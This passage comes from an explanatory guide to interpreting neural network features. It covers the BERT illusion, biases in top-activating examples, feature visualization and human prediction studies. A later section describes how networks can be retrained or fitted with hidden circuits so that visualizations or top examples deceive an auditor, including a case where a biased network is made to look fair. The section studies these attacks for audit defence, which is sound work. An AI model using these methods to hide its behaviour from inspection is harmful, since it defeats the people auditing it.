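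Positive and negative activations need separate samples because a neuron may have a different effect for each sign. Taking only the highest values would miss the negative side, and sorting by absolute size would mix two patterns in one list. Arora and colleagues treat each sign as a separate feature. For example, they list neuron 1694 in layer 16 with a plus sign and describe that side as responding to "hot" and its variants. Features in a ReLU-based SAE never have negative activations, so each needs only one list.

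Gated neurons need a separate list for each combination of signs, as the "again" neuron showed. Gerstner and Schütze record the 16 strongest cases for each combination and let each text appear only once per list, so one repetitive passage can't take several places.

### The BERT illusion

The worry about strongest examples comes in large part from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most strongly and looked for a shared pattern.

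The top sentences for a neuron often shared a pattern, but the pattern depended on the corpus. For neuron 221, they suggested one concept in one corpus and a different concept in another. The neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns each. Someone who had used a single corpus would have seen consistent examples, written a simple description and had no reason to doubt it.

Two controls helped explain this. Random directions in BERT's activation space also produced lists that seemed meaningful, so a coherent list isn't evidence that the model uses the neuron or direction behind it to represent a concept. The other control, lists of randomly chosen sentences, showed how readily people see patterns that aren't there.

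Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each corpus contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and human readers make mistakes. BERT also places sentences with related meanings near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

A small calculation shows how the first two causes work together. Suppose sentences differ in only two properties, A for how much a sentence resembles a list and B for how much it concerns past events, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A neuron computes

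$$a = 0.6\,A + 0.8\,B$$

In a corpus of recipes, B is always near zero, so the top sentences are all lists, with activations of about 6. In a corpus of history books, A is always near zero, so the top sentences all concern past events, with activations of about 8. "Lists" and "past events" each predict the neuron's activations in one corpus, but neither describes the neuron. Merging the corpora doesn't help if the researcher takes only the top ten sentences, because they would all come from the history books. The researcher needs a separate list for each corpus, or a sample that includes sentences with weaker activations.

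Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished global concepts, which a direction tracks across all kinds of text, from dataset-level concepts, which it tracks within one corpus. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several datasets. A dataset-level description can still be useful if nobody applies it to other datasets.

Later work on SAE features supports part of the warning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some components fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models with random weights. As with the random directions in BERT, a readable explanation may reflect regularities in the text more than what the model has learned.

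Other results are less worrying. Paulo and colleagues found that an entirely untrained SAE scored only slightly above chance, with a median detection score of 0.54 against 0.74 for a trained one. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model whose weights they had shuffled. They found many features that responded to a single token, but couldn't make sense of most of the others. The random baselines that did well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* still learned some of their components from data, which may explain part of the difference.

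Scores also changed little when Paulo and colleagues replaced one broad corpus, RedPajama-v2, with another, the Pile. The median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76. But both corpora are large mixtures of text, so this is a much milder change than moving from Quora to novels. Similar scores also don't show that a feature's descriptions stayed the same.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a more varied comparison, using four corpora and the ten sentences that activate each feature most strongly. It includes only features that are active in all four corpora, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the features that depend most on the kind of text.

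The same question came up in November 2026, after the interpretability company Goodfire published evidence that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the result was based on, and proposed further tests on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and patterns that the model must learn within the prompt. The post contains no evidence that Goodfire's descriptions would fail on such text. But one reason to interpret models is to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and descriptions based only on ordinary documents have not been tested in those situations.

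### A bias that the strongest images missed

The strongest examples can mislead even within a single dataset. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) gave a network a known bias and checked whether examples revealed it. The network classified white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In the training images, squares were usually on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, they placed 40% of the images by this rule and the rest at random, so position matched shape about 60% of the time (40% plus a third of the remaining 60%).

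They then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign of the preference for the left. They also drew six images at random from those with activations near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. This would be expected if being on the left raised the score of other shapes and being elsewhere lowered the score of squares. For large, clear squares, shape may have affected the score so strongly that position hardly changed the ranking.

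Six images are few, but O'Mahony and colleagues also used the method on real photographs. A network had learned to recognise blonde hair from 162,770 pictures of celebrities, of which fewer than 1% showed blonde men. For each class, blonde and not blonde, they took the 2,000 pictures with activations nearest zero. These made up 2.4% of the training pictures but included 55% of the network's errors. After removing pictures with doubtful labels, they sorted the rest into three clusters. One contained people who were clearly blonde but had features associated with men, such as short hair. Retraining the final layer on data chosen this way raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.8% to 85.5% but lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 90.9%.

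The experiments covered only output neurons, where an activation near zero means that the network is undecided about the class, so it makes sense that a secondary cue would show up there. A weak activation in an SAE doesn't mean this, because zero is the feature's inactive state. O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to future work, so their results show that examining only the strongest activations can miss a real influence, but not where to look for one in other features.

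### Do the strongest activations matter most?

There is a reasonable case for using the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues found that their interpretations fitted higher activation intervals better than lower ones. They suggest that some weak activations may be errors of the SAE, for instance if a feature's direction is slightly different from the ideal one. They also argue that strong activations deserve the most attention because they change the output more. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost proportional to its activation. For larger models, they have only a heuristic argument.

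Even if the effect is exactly proportional to the activation, the argument for the strongest examples applies only to individual tokens, not to their combined effect. In the table at the start of this section, an activation of 9 has nine times the effect of an activation of 1, but the lowest band has 800 times as many tokens as the highest. If each token is at the middle of its band, the total activation is 80,000 in the lowest band and 900 in the highest.

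Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this directly in the image network ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Averaging the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total, gave the neuron's impact I on an image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated the share of its impact that came from the top fraction β:

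$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The table gives averages across neurons, and its last column is each share of the impact divided by the share of images.

| Strongest images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact | Impact per image, compared with the average |
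|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

The images that activate a neuron most strongly matter more individually, but a list of 15, as used in one popular method, misses over 99% of the neuron's impact. The strongest images account for more of the impact in later layers, with the top 10% contributing 12% in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers. Weaker images can also have different content. One neuron in that last group responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

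These percentages don't apply directly to SAE features. An SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, and setting it to zero there changes nothing, so all of its impact comes from the small share of inputs that activate it. Feature 4117 still activates on 100,000 tokens, and the 20 with the highest activations could account for most of its impact only if the effect of zeroing the feature grew far faster than its activation.

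The best sample also depends on how people will use the description. If a fraud monitor raises an alarm only when a feature's activation exceeds 8, its users mainly need to know what the inputs that produce activations above 8 have in common. If they treat any activation as a sign of fraud, they need examples from the whole range.

### What to state about the examples

To judge a set of examples, readers need to know where they came from. The researcher should name the corpus and give its size, since a feature may look different in other text or not activate at all. The researcher should also report how long the passages are and how start markers were handled.

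The researcher should also state the sampling rule precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. For top examples, the rule should include the number of examples, the sign of the activations and, for images, how activations were combined across positions. Activation levels should be defined by percentile or by fraction of the maximum. For random samples, it helps to report more than one draw, because scores can vary between them. The researcher should also report how many examples were found for each feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a feature needs only one activating sentence to receive an explanation, so some explanations rest on fewer than the intended ten.

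Finally, the researcher should give the share of activations that the examples cover. The top 20 activations of feature 4117 make up 0.02% of its activations by count and about 0.1% of its total activation. For a random sample, the share matters less than the sample's size, since even 200 random examples give a fair idea of what is common among 100,000. A top-k list doesn't show what is common, and its share can be tiny. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports features that are active on more than 90% of tokens. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, the top 20 would be fewer than one in 450,000 of such a feature's activations.

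Gerstner and Schütze publish enough data to make this calculation for the "again" neuron. Their corpus is a random subset of Dolma, a collection of training text, and has 45,734 texts and slightly more than 20 million tokens. The combination in which "again" is often the next token occurred on 17.34% of tokens, or about 3.5 million. Their 16 examples are therefore about one in every 217,000 of these cases.

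## Generated images compared with natural examples

A dataset contains only the examples that somebody collected. For image networks, researchers can also generate an image that activates a feature strongly, a method called feature visualization. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts each pixel slightly to raise it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the version that later studies usually test, which takes 2,560 steps.

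Written as an optimization problem, the aim is to find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here a(x) is the feature's activation on image x, and 𝒳 is the set of images to search. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. If 𝒳 is a dataset and λ is zero, x* is the example in the dataset that activates the feature most. Finding that example and generating an image are therefore the same problem with different limits on the search.

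The result also depends on what a(x) measures, which can be the activation at one position in the image or an average over all positions. For an output feature such as "cat", a(x) can be the raw score or the probability that the network calculates from it. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw score, possibly because the easiest way to make "cat" more probable is often to make every other class less probable.

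### Why unconstrained images look like noise

Without a penalty, the program produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activates the feature but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think layers that skip pixels are an important part of the cause.

Suppose a layer applies a three-pixel-wide window to a row of pixels, moving it two pixels at a time. The window covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall in only one. If all the weights are equal, brightening pixel 3 raises the layer's total output twice as much as brightening pixel 4. Each step in generating an image to increase this total then adds twice as much brightness to alternate pixels, so stripes build up even though the layer doesn't detect stripes.

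Researchers suppress such patterns by restricting the search, which they call regularization. The table lists the main approaches. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the last one, MACO. Both MACO and the approach listed above it represent an image as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, each with a strength and a position.

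| Approach | What it adds to the search | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Also suppresses real fine detail, such as edges |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up | Deeper networks need more and larger transformations |
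| Learned prior | Searches only among images that a second, generative model can produce | It is unclear which parts of the picture come from the second model |
| Rescaled frequencies | Adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, and favours the broad ones | Fine patterns return in recent, deeper networks |
| Fixed frequencies (MACO) | Holds each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only its position | May hide a cue that would require an unnatural image |

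Olah and colleagues arrange feature visualization methods on a scale from no regularization to dataset examples. Images from methods closer to dataset examples look more realistic but are more likely to include things unrelated to the activation.

Regularization also pulls the image away from the true maximum. Fel and colleagues applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and measured the raw score the network gave the target class for the generated images. The score was 3.22 with the usual transformations and 12.4 without them, although the images made without them were less natural. A published image is therefore the strongest one found among images a person might be able to read, and much stronger ones may exist.

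### Separating causes from coincidences

In natural images, whatever activates a feature can appear alongside things that don't affect it. A photograph that shows a dog's eye usually shows the rest of its face, so the top-activating photographs for an eye detector and a face detector could look the same. Olah and colleagues argued that a generated image separates the causes of an activation from things that only correlate with them. The image is generated to raise the activation, so a muzzle is unlikely to appear unless it raises the activation.

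A generated image can isolate what a feature responds to only as far as the regularization allows. A generative model trained on photographs of whole dogs, for example, may draw the face around an eye even if the feature responds only to the eye.

A single generated image can also mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a feature in Inception v1 whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the feature responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, favouring variety can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

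### Can people predict activations from the images?

If generated images show what causes an activation, people who study them should be able to predict how the feature will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception v1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial, participants studied nine images that activated a feature strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the feature's activation range, and had to choose the one with the higher activation, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

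The ten participants were right 82% of the time (±4) with generated images and 92% (±2) with natural photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with generated images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and natural images were still more helpful for features that the researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret.

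These figures are probably close to the best people can do, because the researchers designed the task to be easy. Both test photographs came from the extremes of activation, so the results provide little information about intermediate activations. The task also couldn't test whether generated images show what causes a feature to activate, because someone who thinks an eye detector responds to whole dogs will still correctly choose the photograph of a dog.

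In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph would change a feature's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the feature and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the feature more strongly. For an eye detector, a patch over the eyes should lower the activation more than one over the ears.

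The study recruited 323 people online, and the two lead researchers also took the test as experts. Accuracy was 67% (±4) with generated images and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs and a mixture of the two. People who saw no reference images scored 60% (±3), presumably because they could often guess that covering the main object would matter. Blurring the reference photographs everywhere except at the most important patch helped no more than the other conditions. The experiment shows that people got no more causal information from generated images than from photographs. It doesn't prove that generated images lack this information, since people may simply find the task hard.

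Both experiments used Inception v1 and the 2017 method, and newer work has used different networks, images and features. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with 174 people on the output features of three networks, including a vision transformer. People did better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over no image. The study had no condition with natural photographs, so it doesn't show that MACO images are better than photographs. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image need not be a good explanation.

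### Newer tests with better features

Part of the difficulty may lie in the features, since the images that activate a polysemantic neuron may have no single clear pattern. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary, using only natural photographs. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most. They then split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, using non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE, and compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. They did the same for an older network, VGG16, and recruited 481 people in all.

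The task resembled Borowski's, but Colin and colleagues noticed that people could solve it by elimination. If the weakly activating photographs are all of monkeys and one of the test photographs shows a monkey, the answer must be the other one, whatever the feature detects. They therefore ran a version in which the contrasting photographs came from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. People were then right 85.1% of the time for dictionary directions and 76.2% for neurons in ResNet-50, and 81.5% and 77.1% in VGG16. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also found that directions, in this case the principal components of a network's activations, were easier to interpret than neurons.

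The comparison tests only whether people can recognise the pattern in a feature's strongest images. When Colin and colleagues inspected the trials by hand, they also found that their control had only partly removed the shortcut.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortcut matters by replacing the strongly activating images in the older task with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about the feature. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Previous work had rated ResNet-50 more interpretable, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

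The shortcut could also have inflated some of Borowski's figures, but it can't explain the whole advantage of natural images. When participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a generated image.

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or to describe the feature in words. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. A click scores 0.5 on a pixel of average activation and 1 on the most active pixel, and between those points the score depends on the pixel's rank. For example, if 80% of the pixels are below average, a pixel more active than 90% of the others is halfway in rank from the average to the top, so a click on it scores 0.75.

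Median click scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a model of similar size trained on labelled photographs. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though it scored lowest on the clicking task and on agreement between different people's descriptions. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that they do. Every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the study can't show how much the generated image contributed.

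### Pictures that show anything at all

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) give three arguments against relying on generated images. They first built a network in which the generated images are unrelated to how a feature responds to photographs.

Their construction uses a unit F that detects feathers, a unit D that detects doughnuts, and a small classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image that a visualization program is generating. This is an easy distinction, because the program starts from noise. In simplified form, a new unit A combines the three:

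$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

Let k be 100, and suppose an image gives F = 8 and D = 3. If the image is a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero, and A equals F, which is 8. If the image is generated, E is 0, the second term is zero, and A equals D, which is 3. A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but the visualization program works only with generated images, so it can raise A only by drawing doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a unit that responds to a chosen picture, so that visualizations of features in the last layer of Inception v1 showed the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every visualization in that layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

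Generated images usually activate a feature far more strongly than any photograph does. In a second construction, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added units that become active only at those higher levels. The generated images for all 512 features in a layer of ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

### Different paths through an ordinary network

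Few networks contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an unmodified Inception v1. They generated an image for each class in the last layer, where the correct meaning of every feature is known. If the image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier features as photographs of cats. They compared activations in every layer by rank correlation and put the result on a scale with two reference points:

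$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{generated}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes, and s_generated is the correlation between a generated image and a photograph of its class. If these were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the similarity would be zero, and a generated cat image would be no closer to a photograph of a cat than to one of an aeroplane.

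The similarity between the network's activations for generated images and for photographs was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network. It rose in the last third, though similar activations there don't prove that the network reached them in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful generated image could differ from photographs in low-level detail such as texture. But they expected it to match them in the middle layers, where features are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and it mostly didn't.

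This evidence is more relevant to everyday research than the circuits are, but it covers only the last layer of one network and one visualization method. Even a good generated image can also be expected to differ somewhat from natural examples. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because most contain sky. An image that left out the sky because it doesn't cause the activation would resemble those photographs less, and Olah and colleagues would count this as a success. This would explain reduced similarity more easily than similarity near zero.

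Newer methods may do better. Fel and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of the same class in the intermediate layers of three newer networks. In all three, MACO images were closer to the photographs than images from the 2017 method were. Their measure differs from Geirhos and colleagues', so the result doesn't show that MACO would pass the same check.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

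Finally, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well a feature's activations can be predicted from its extremes. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which images give the feature its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, but otherwise knows only that a neural network computes the feature. Guessing the midpoint for every other image would never be wrong by more than half the range, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any method guarantee a correct answer to whether an image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

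A function of one number shows why. Suppose the activation is 0 when the input is 0, rises steadily, and reaches 1 when the input is 1. Both of these functions fit:

$$f(x) = x^{10} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 1-(1-x)^{10}$$

At x = 0.5, the first function is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Their extremes are identical, so the researcher can't use them to determine which function is right, and any prediction for x = 0.5 will be wrong by about half the range or more for one of the functions.

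Even for much simpler functions, knowing which images give the highest and lowest activations may not determine the activations in between. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of the brightness of two pixels, with positive weights that add up to 1. It is highest, at 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and lowest, at 0, when both are dark. If only the left pixel is bright, the activation equals the left weight, which could be anything between 0 and 1. With a single pixel, the activation would be a straight line, which two points determine. A limit on how much the activation can change between similar images also helps, if it is strict enough.

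The proof rules out a guarantee that predictions will be correct, but it doesn't establish how often they will fail. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with generated images, probably because they assumed that the feature would respond to things that looked similar. The proof doesn't cover cases where that assumption is correct, because the assumption adds knowledge about the function.

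The proof's lesson also applies to natural top-activating examples, because a list of the 20 strongest photographs doesn't show how much less the others activate the feature. The other two arguments don't apply. In the doughnut circuit, the strongest photographs would still show feathers, so comparing them with the generated image would reveal the trick. And photographs necessarily pass a test of whether the network processes them like photographs, although the strongest ones may still be unusual.

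### Tampering with either kind of example

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can mislead an auditor without adding a visible circuit to a network. They retrained existing networks, keeping the structure the same, so that the generated image for a feature resembled an unrelated picture of their choice. The networks' behaviour on natural images barely changed. The natural images that most strongly activated the feature also stayed largely the same, so Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking them to detect this kind of tampering.

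Natural examples can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that different photographs became the strongest examples for a feature, with almost no loss of accuracy. One aim was to test whether a biased network could be made to look fair to someone inspecting these examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite this work when they warn that even using generated and natural images together may not be reliable.

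In both cases, the altered feature really does activate on the examples. But the auditor wrongly assumes that they represent what the feature does on other inputs, or what the whole network does.

One reply is that a tampered network shows only what is possible. A team that trained its own network has no reason to suspect a hidden doughnut detector, and ordinary training isn't known to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They say that such an attack may rarely be plausible and that they built the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. They still recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. The dog-fur feature was studied in this way. Generated images suggested that texture was the cause, and photographs then supported that explanation. A researcher could test it further by editing the photographs.

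The reply doesn't help a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization isn't a reliable tool for an auditor who didn't train the network.

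## Working out which part of an example the feature responds to

Suppose the 20 photographs that activate a feature most strongly all show a dog with a tennis ball. The descriptions "dog", "ball", "dog with a ball" and "yellow disc" fit all 20 equally well. More photographs of the same kind won't help, because the properties are confounded, meaning that they occur together so regularly that you can't tell from the examples which one the feature responds to. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that the usual descriptions of SAE features report what the examples have in common, not what the feature represents.

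### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can separate confounded properties by editing the examples. For the dog and the ball, this takes four versions of one photograph: the original, one without the ball, one without the dog and one without either. The table gives activations for five imaginary features.

| Photograph | "Dog" | "Ball" | "Dog with a ball" | "Dog or ball" | Dog and ball both contribute |
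|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and ball | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ball removed | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Dog removed | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single edit can mislead. If the researcher removes only the dog from the "dog with a ball" example, the activation drops from 9 to 0, and "dog" looks like the right description. For the "dog or ball" feature, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. All four versions together show whether the two properties depend on each other:

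$$I = a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{dog only}} - a_{\text{ball only}} + a_{\text{neither}}$$

The value of I is 9 for "dog with a ball", −9 for "dog or ball" and zero for the other three features. However, a value of 9 doesn't prove that the feature checks for a combination. A neuron that adds 8 for a dog and 8 for a ball, subtracts 7 and applies a ReLU would have activations of 9 for both, 1 for either alone and 0 for neither, much like a "dog with a ball" feature. A very clear photograph of a dog might then activate it strongly even without a ball.

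None of these edits shows whether the feature responds to "ball" or "yellow disc", so researchers also need to test a blue ball and a yellow plate. If the activation is 1 for the blue ball and 8 for the plate, "yellow disc" is the better description. Testing every combination of n properties requires 2ⁿ versions of the photograph, or 1,024 for ten properties, so researchers usually test only the properties they suspect matter.

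The equivalent for text is a minimal pair, two passages that differ in one respect. Feature 4117, which seemed to detect units of measurement in recipes or other instructions, could be tested on two such pairs, with its activation recorded at the marked word:

- Pour a «litre» of water into the pan.
- She poured a «litre» of water into the pan.
- Pour the «rest» of the water into the pan.
- She poured the «rest» of the water into the pan.

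If the activations were 7, 7, 0 and 0, the feature would respond to the unit whether or not the sentence is an instruction. If they were 7, 0, 0 and 0, the description would need to mention instructions.

Most current language models process text from left to right, so the activation on a token can depend on that token and earlier ones but not on later ones. In the four top examples for feature 4117, the words "flour", "salt", "olive oil" and "vanilla" all come after the marked token. They make the excerpts look like recipes, but they can't have affected the activations. An edit that tests what caused the activation has to change the marked token or the text before it.

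Whether an edit should change a feature's activation depends on what the feature is claimed to respond to. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a grammatical feature should stay active when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not. For example, replacing "dogs" with "tables" should make little difference to a feature explained as "plural noun", but it should end the activation of one explained as "the word 'dogs'".

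*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies this design to features for kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier step. One set of passages has the reasoning without cue words such as "wait", and another has the cue words without the reasoning. An SAE trained on whole chunks of text still detected backtracking in 66% of the passages without cue words, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens. Both sets are necessary because a feature that activated on everything would also activate on the passages without cue words.

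### Common reading errors

Descriptions written in a single pass are often wrong in ways that such tests can expose. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the descriptions of 50 SAE features by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. The other seven described the input, although those features were mainly about predicting the next token.

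Readers may describe the whole passage when the feature responds to something more specific at the marked tokens. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give the example of a feature first described as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. It turned out to respond mainly to informal French phrasing. English text about troubleshooting would be a hard negative here. The revised description still mentions troubleshooting, and French text about another subject would show whether that is warranted. Readers can also pick the wrong word. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a description that attributed a feature's activation to the preposition "on", although the feature responds to nouns connected with television.

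Cutting an excerpt too short can remove the cause of the activation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one feature on 255,994 tokens from the model's vocabulary, each placed alone after the start-of-text marker. None activated it. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". A reader who saw only those words might describe the feature as "positive qualities" and miss its dependence on "Despite". Including more of the preceding text, or testing the same word with and without its context, exposes this error.

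Another error is to describe a feature by topic when it responds to particular words. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that Neuronpedia's method described as mentions of terrestrial contexts, such as habitats, animals and planets. The feature responded to the word "terrestrial" and even to the fragment "restrial". A passage about land animals that avoids the word is a good hard negative. Similarly, a feature described as detecting synchronization in computer code, especially constructs called locks, might respond to the word "lock" in any context. Han and colleagues tested this with sentences about other kinds of lock, such as a man turning the lock on a door. The feature stayed inactive, so the topic mattered in this case.

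The error matters more when the supposed topic is an ability, such as reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected SAE features that were much more active on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, counting even small increases. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 or a DeepSeek model, 23 to 66% of the features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

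Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples written by a language model. These were either texts without reasoning that raised the activation above half its maximum, or paraphrases of reasoning that lowered it below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, so a feature could follow reasoning fairly well in ordinary text and still fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may spread its reasoning over many features. But the results show that a difference in activation between reasoning and other text is poor evidence for the label "reasoning".

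They suggest that the SAE's penalty on active features makes this error likely. Suppose the dictionary directions are at right angles and λ, the weight of the penalty, is 1. To minimise its loss, the SAE then reduces the size of each coefficient by λ/2, or 0.5, and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. A cue word that contributes 3 along one direction keeps a coefficient of 2.5. Reasoning with the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions, contributes only 0.3 along each, so the SAE sets all of its coefficients to zero. Real SAE training is more complicated, so this example shows a possible cause but doesn't prove that it operates in practice.

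A description can also identify the right kind of property at the wrong level of generality. Han and colleagues tested a feature that Neuronpedia's method had described as English negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and the evidence suggested that it responded only to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more cases. A feature described as third-person singular verbs responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and one described as instructions for web development responded to code in the programming language Dart. In both cases, text written from the broad description did not activate the feature.

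Descriptions that are too narrow are harder to catch, because every example that fits them does activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne give the example of a description that read only "so far". A human investigator found that the feature also responded to "thus far" and "to date". Finding such counterexamples requires testing text that the description doesn't cover, such as synonyms.

Finally, a reader may find a pattern where there is none, as people did with the random sentences in the BERT study. This can happen by chance if there are enough properties to notice. Suppose a reader could notice any of 1,000 independent properties, each present in half of all passages. The chance that all ten examples share a particular property is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that they share at least one of the thousand is about 62%. Ten new activating examples would almost certainly break the pattern,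 since the chance that they all share that same property is only 1 in 1,024. This test works only if the reader writes down the description before seeing the new examples, because otherwise they could choose a new pattern to fit them.

### Attribution and accentuation

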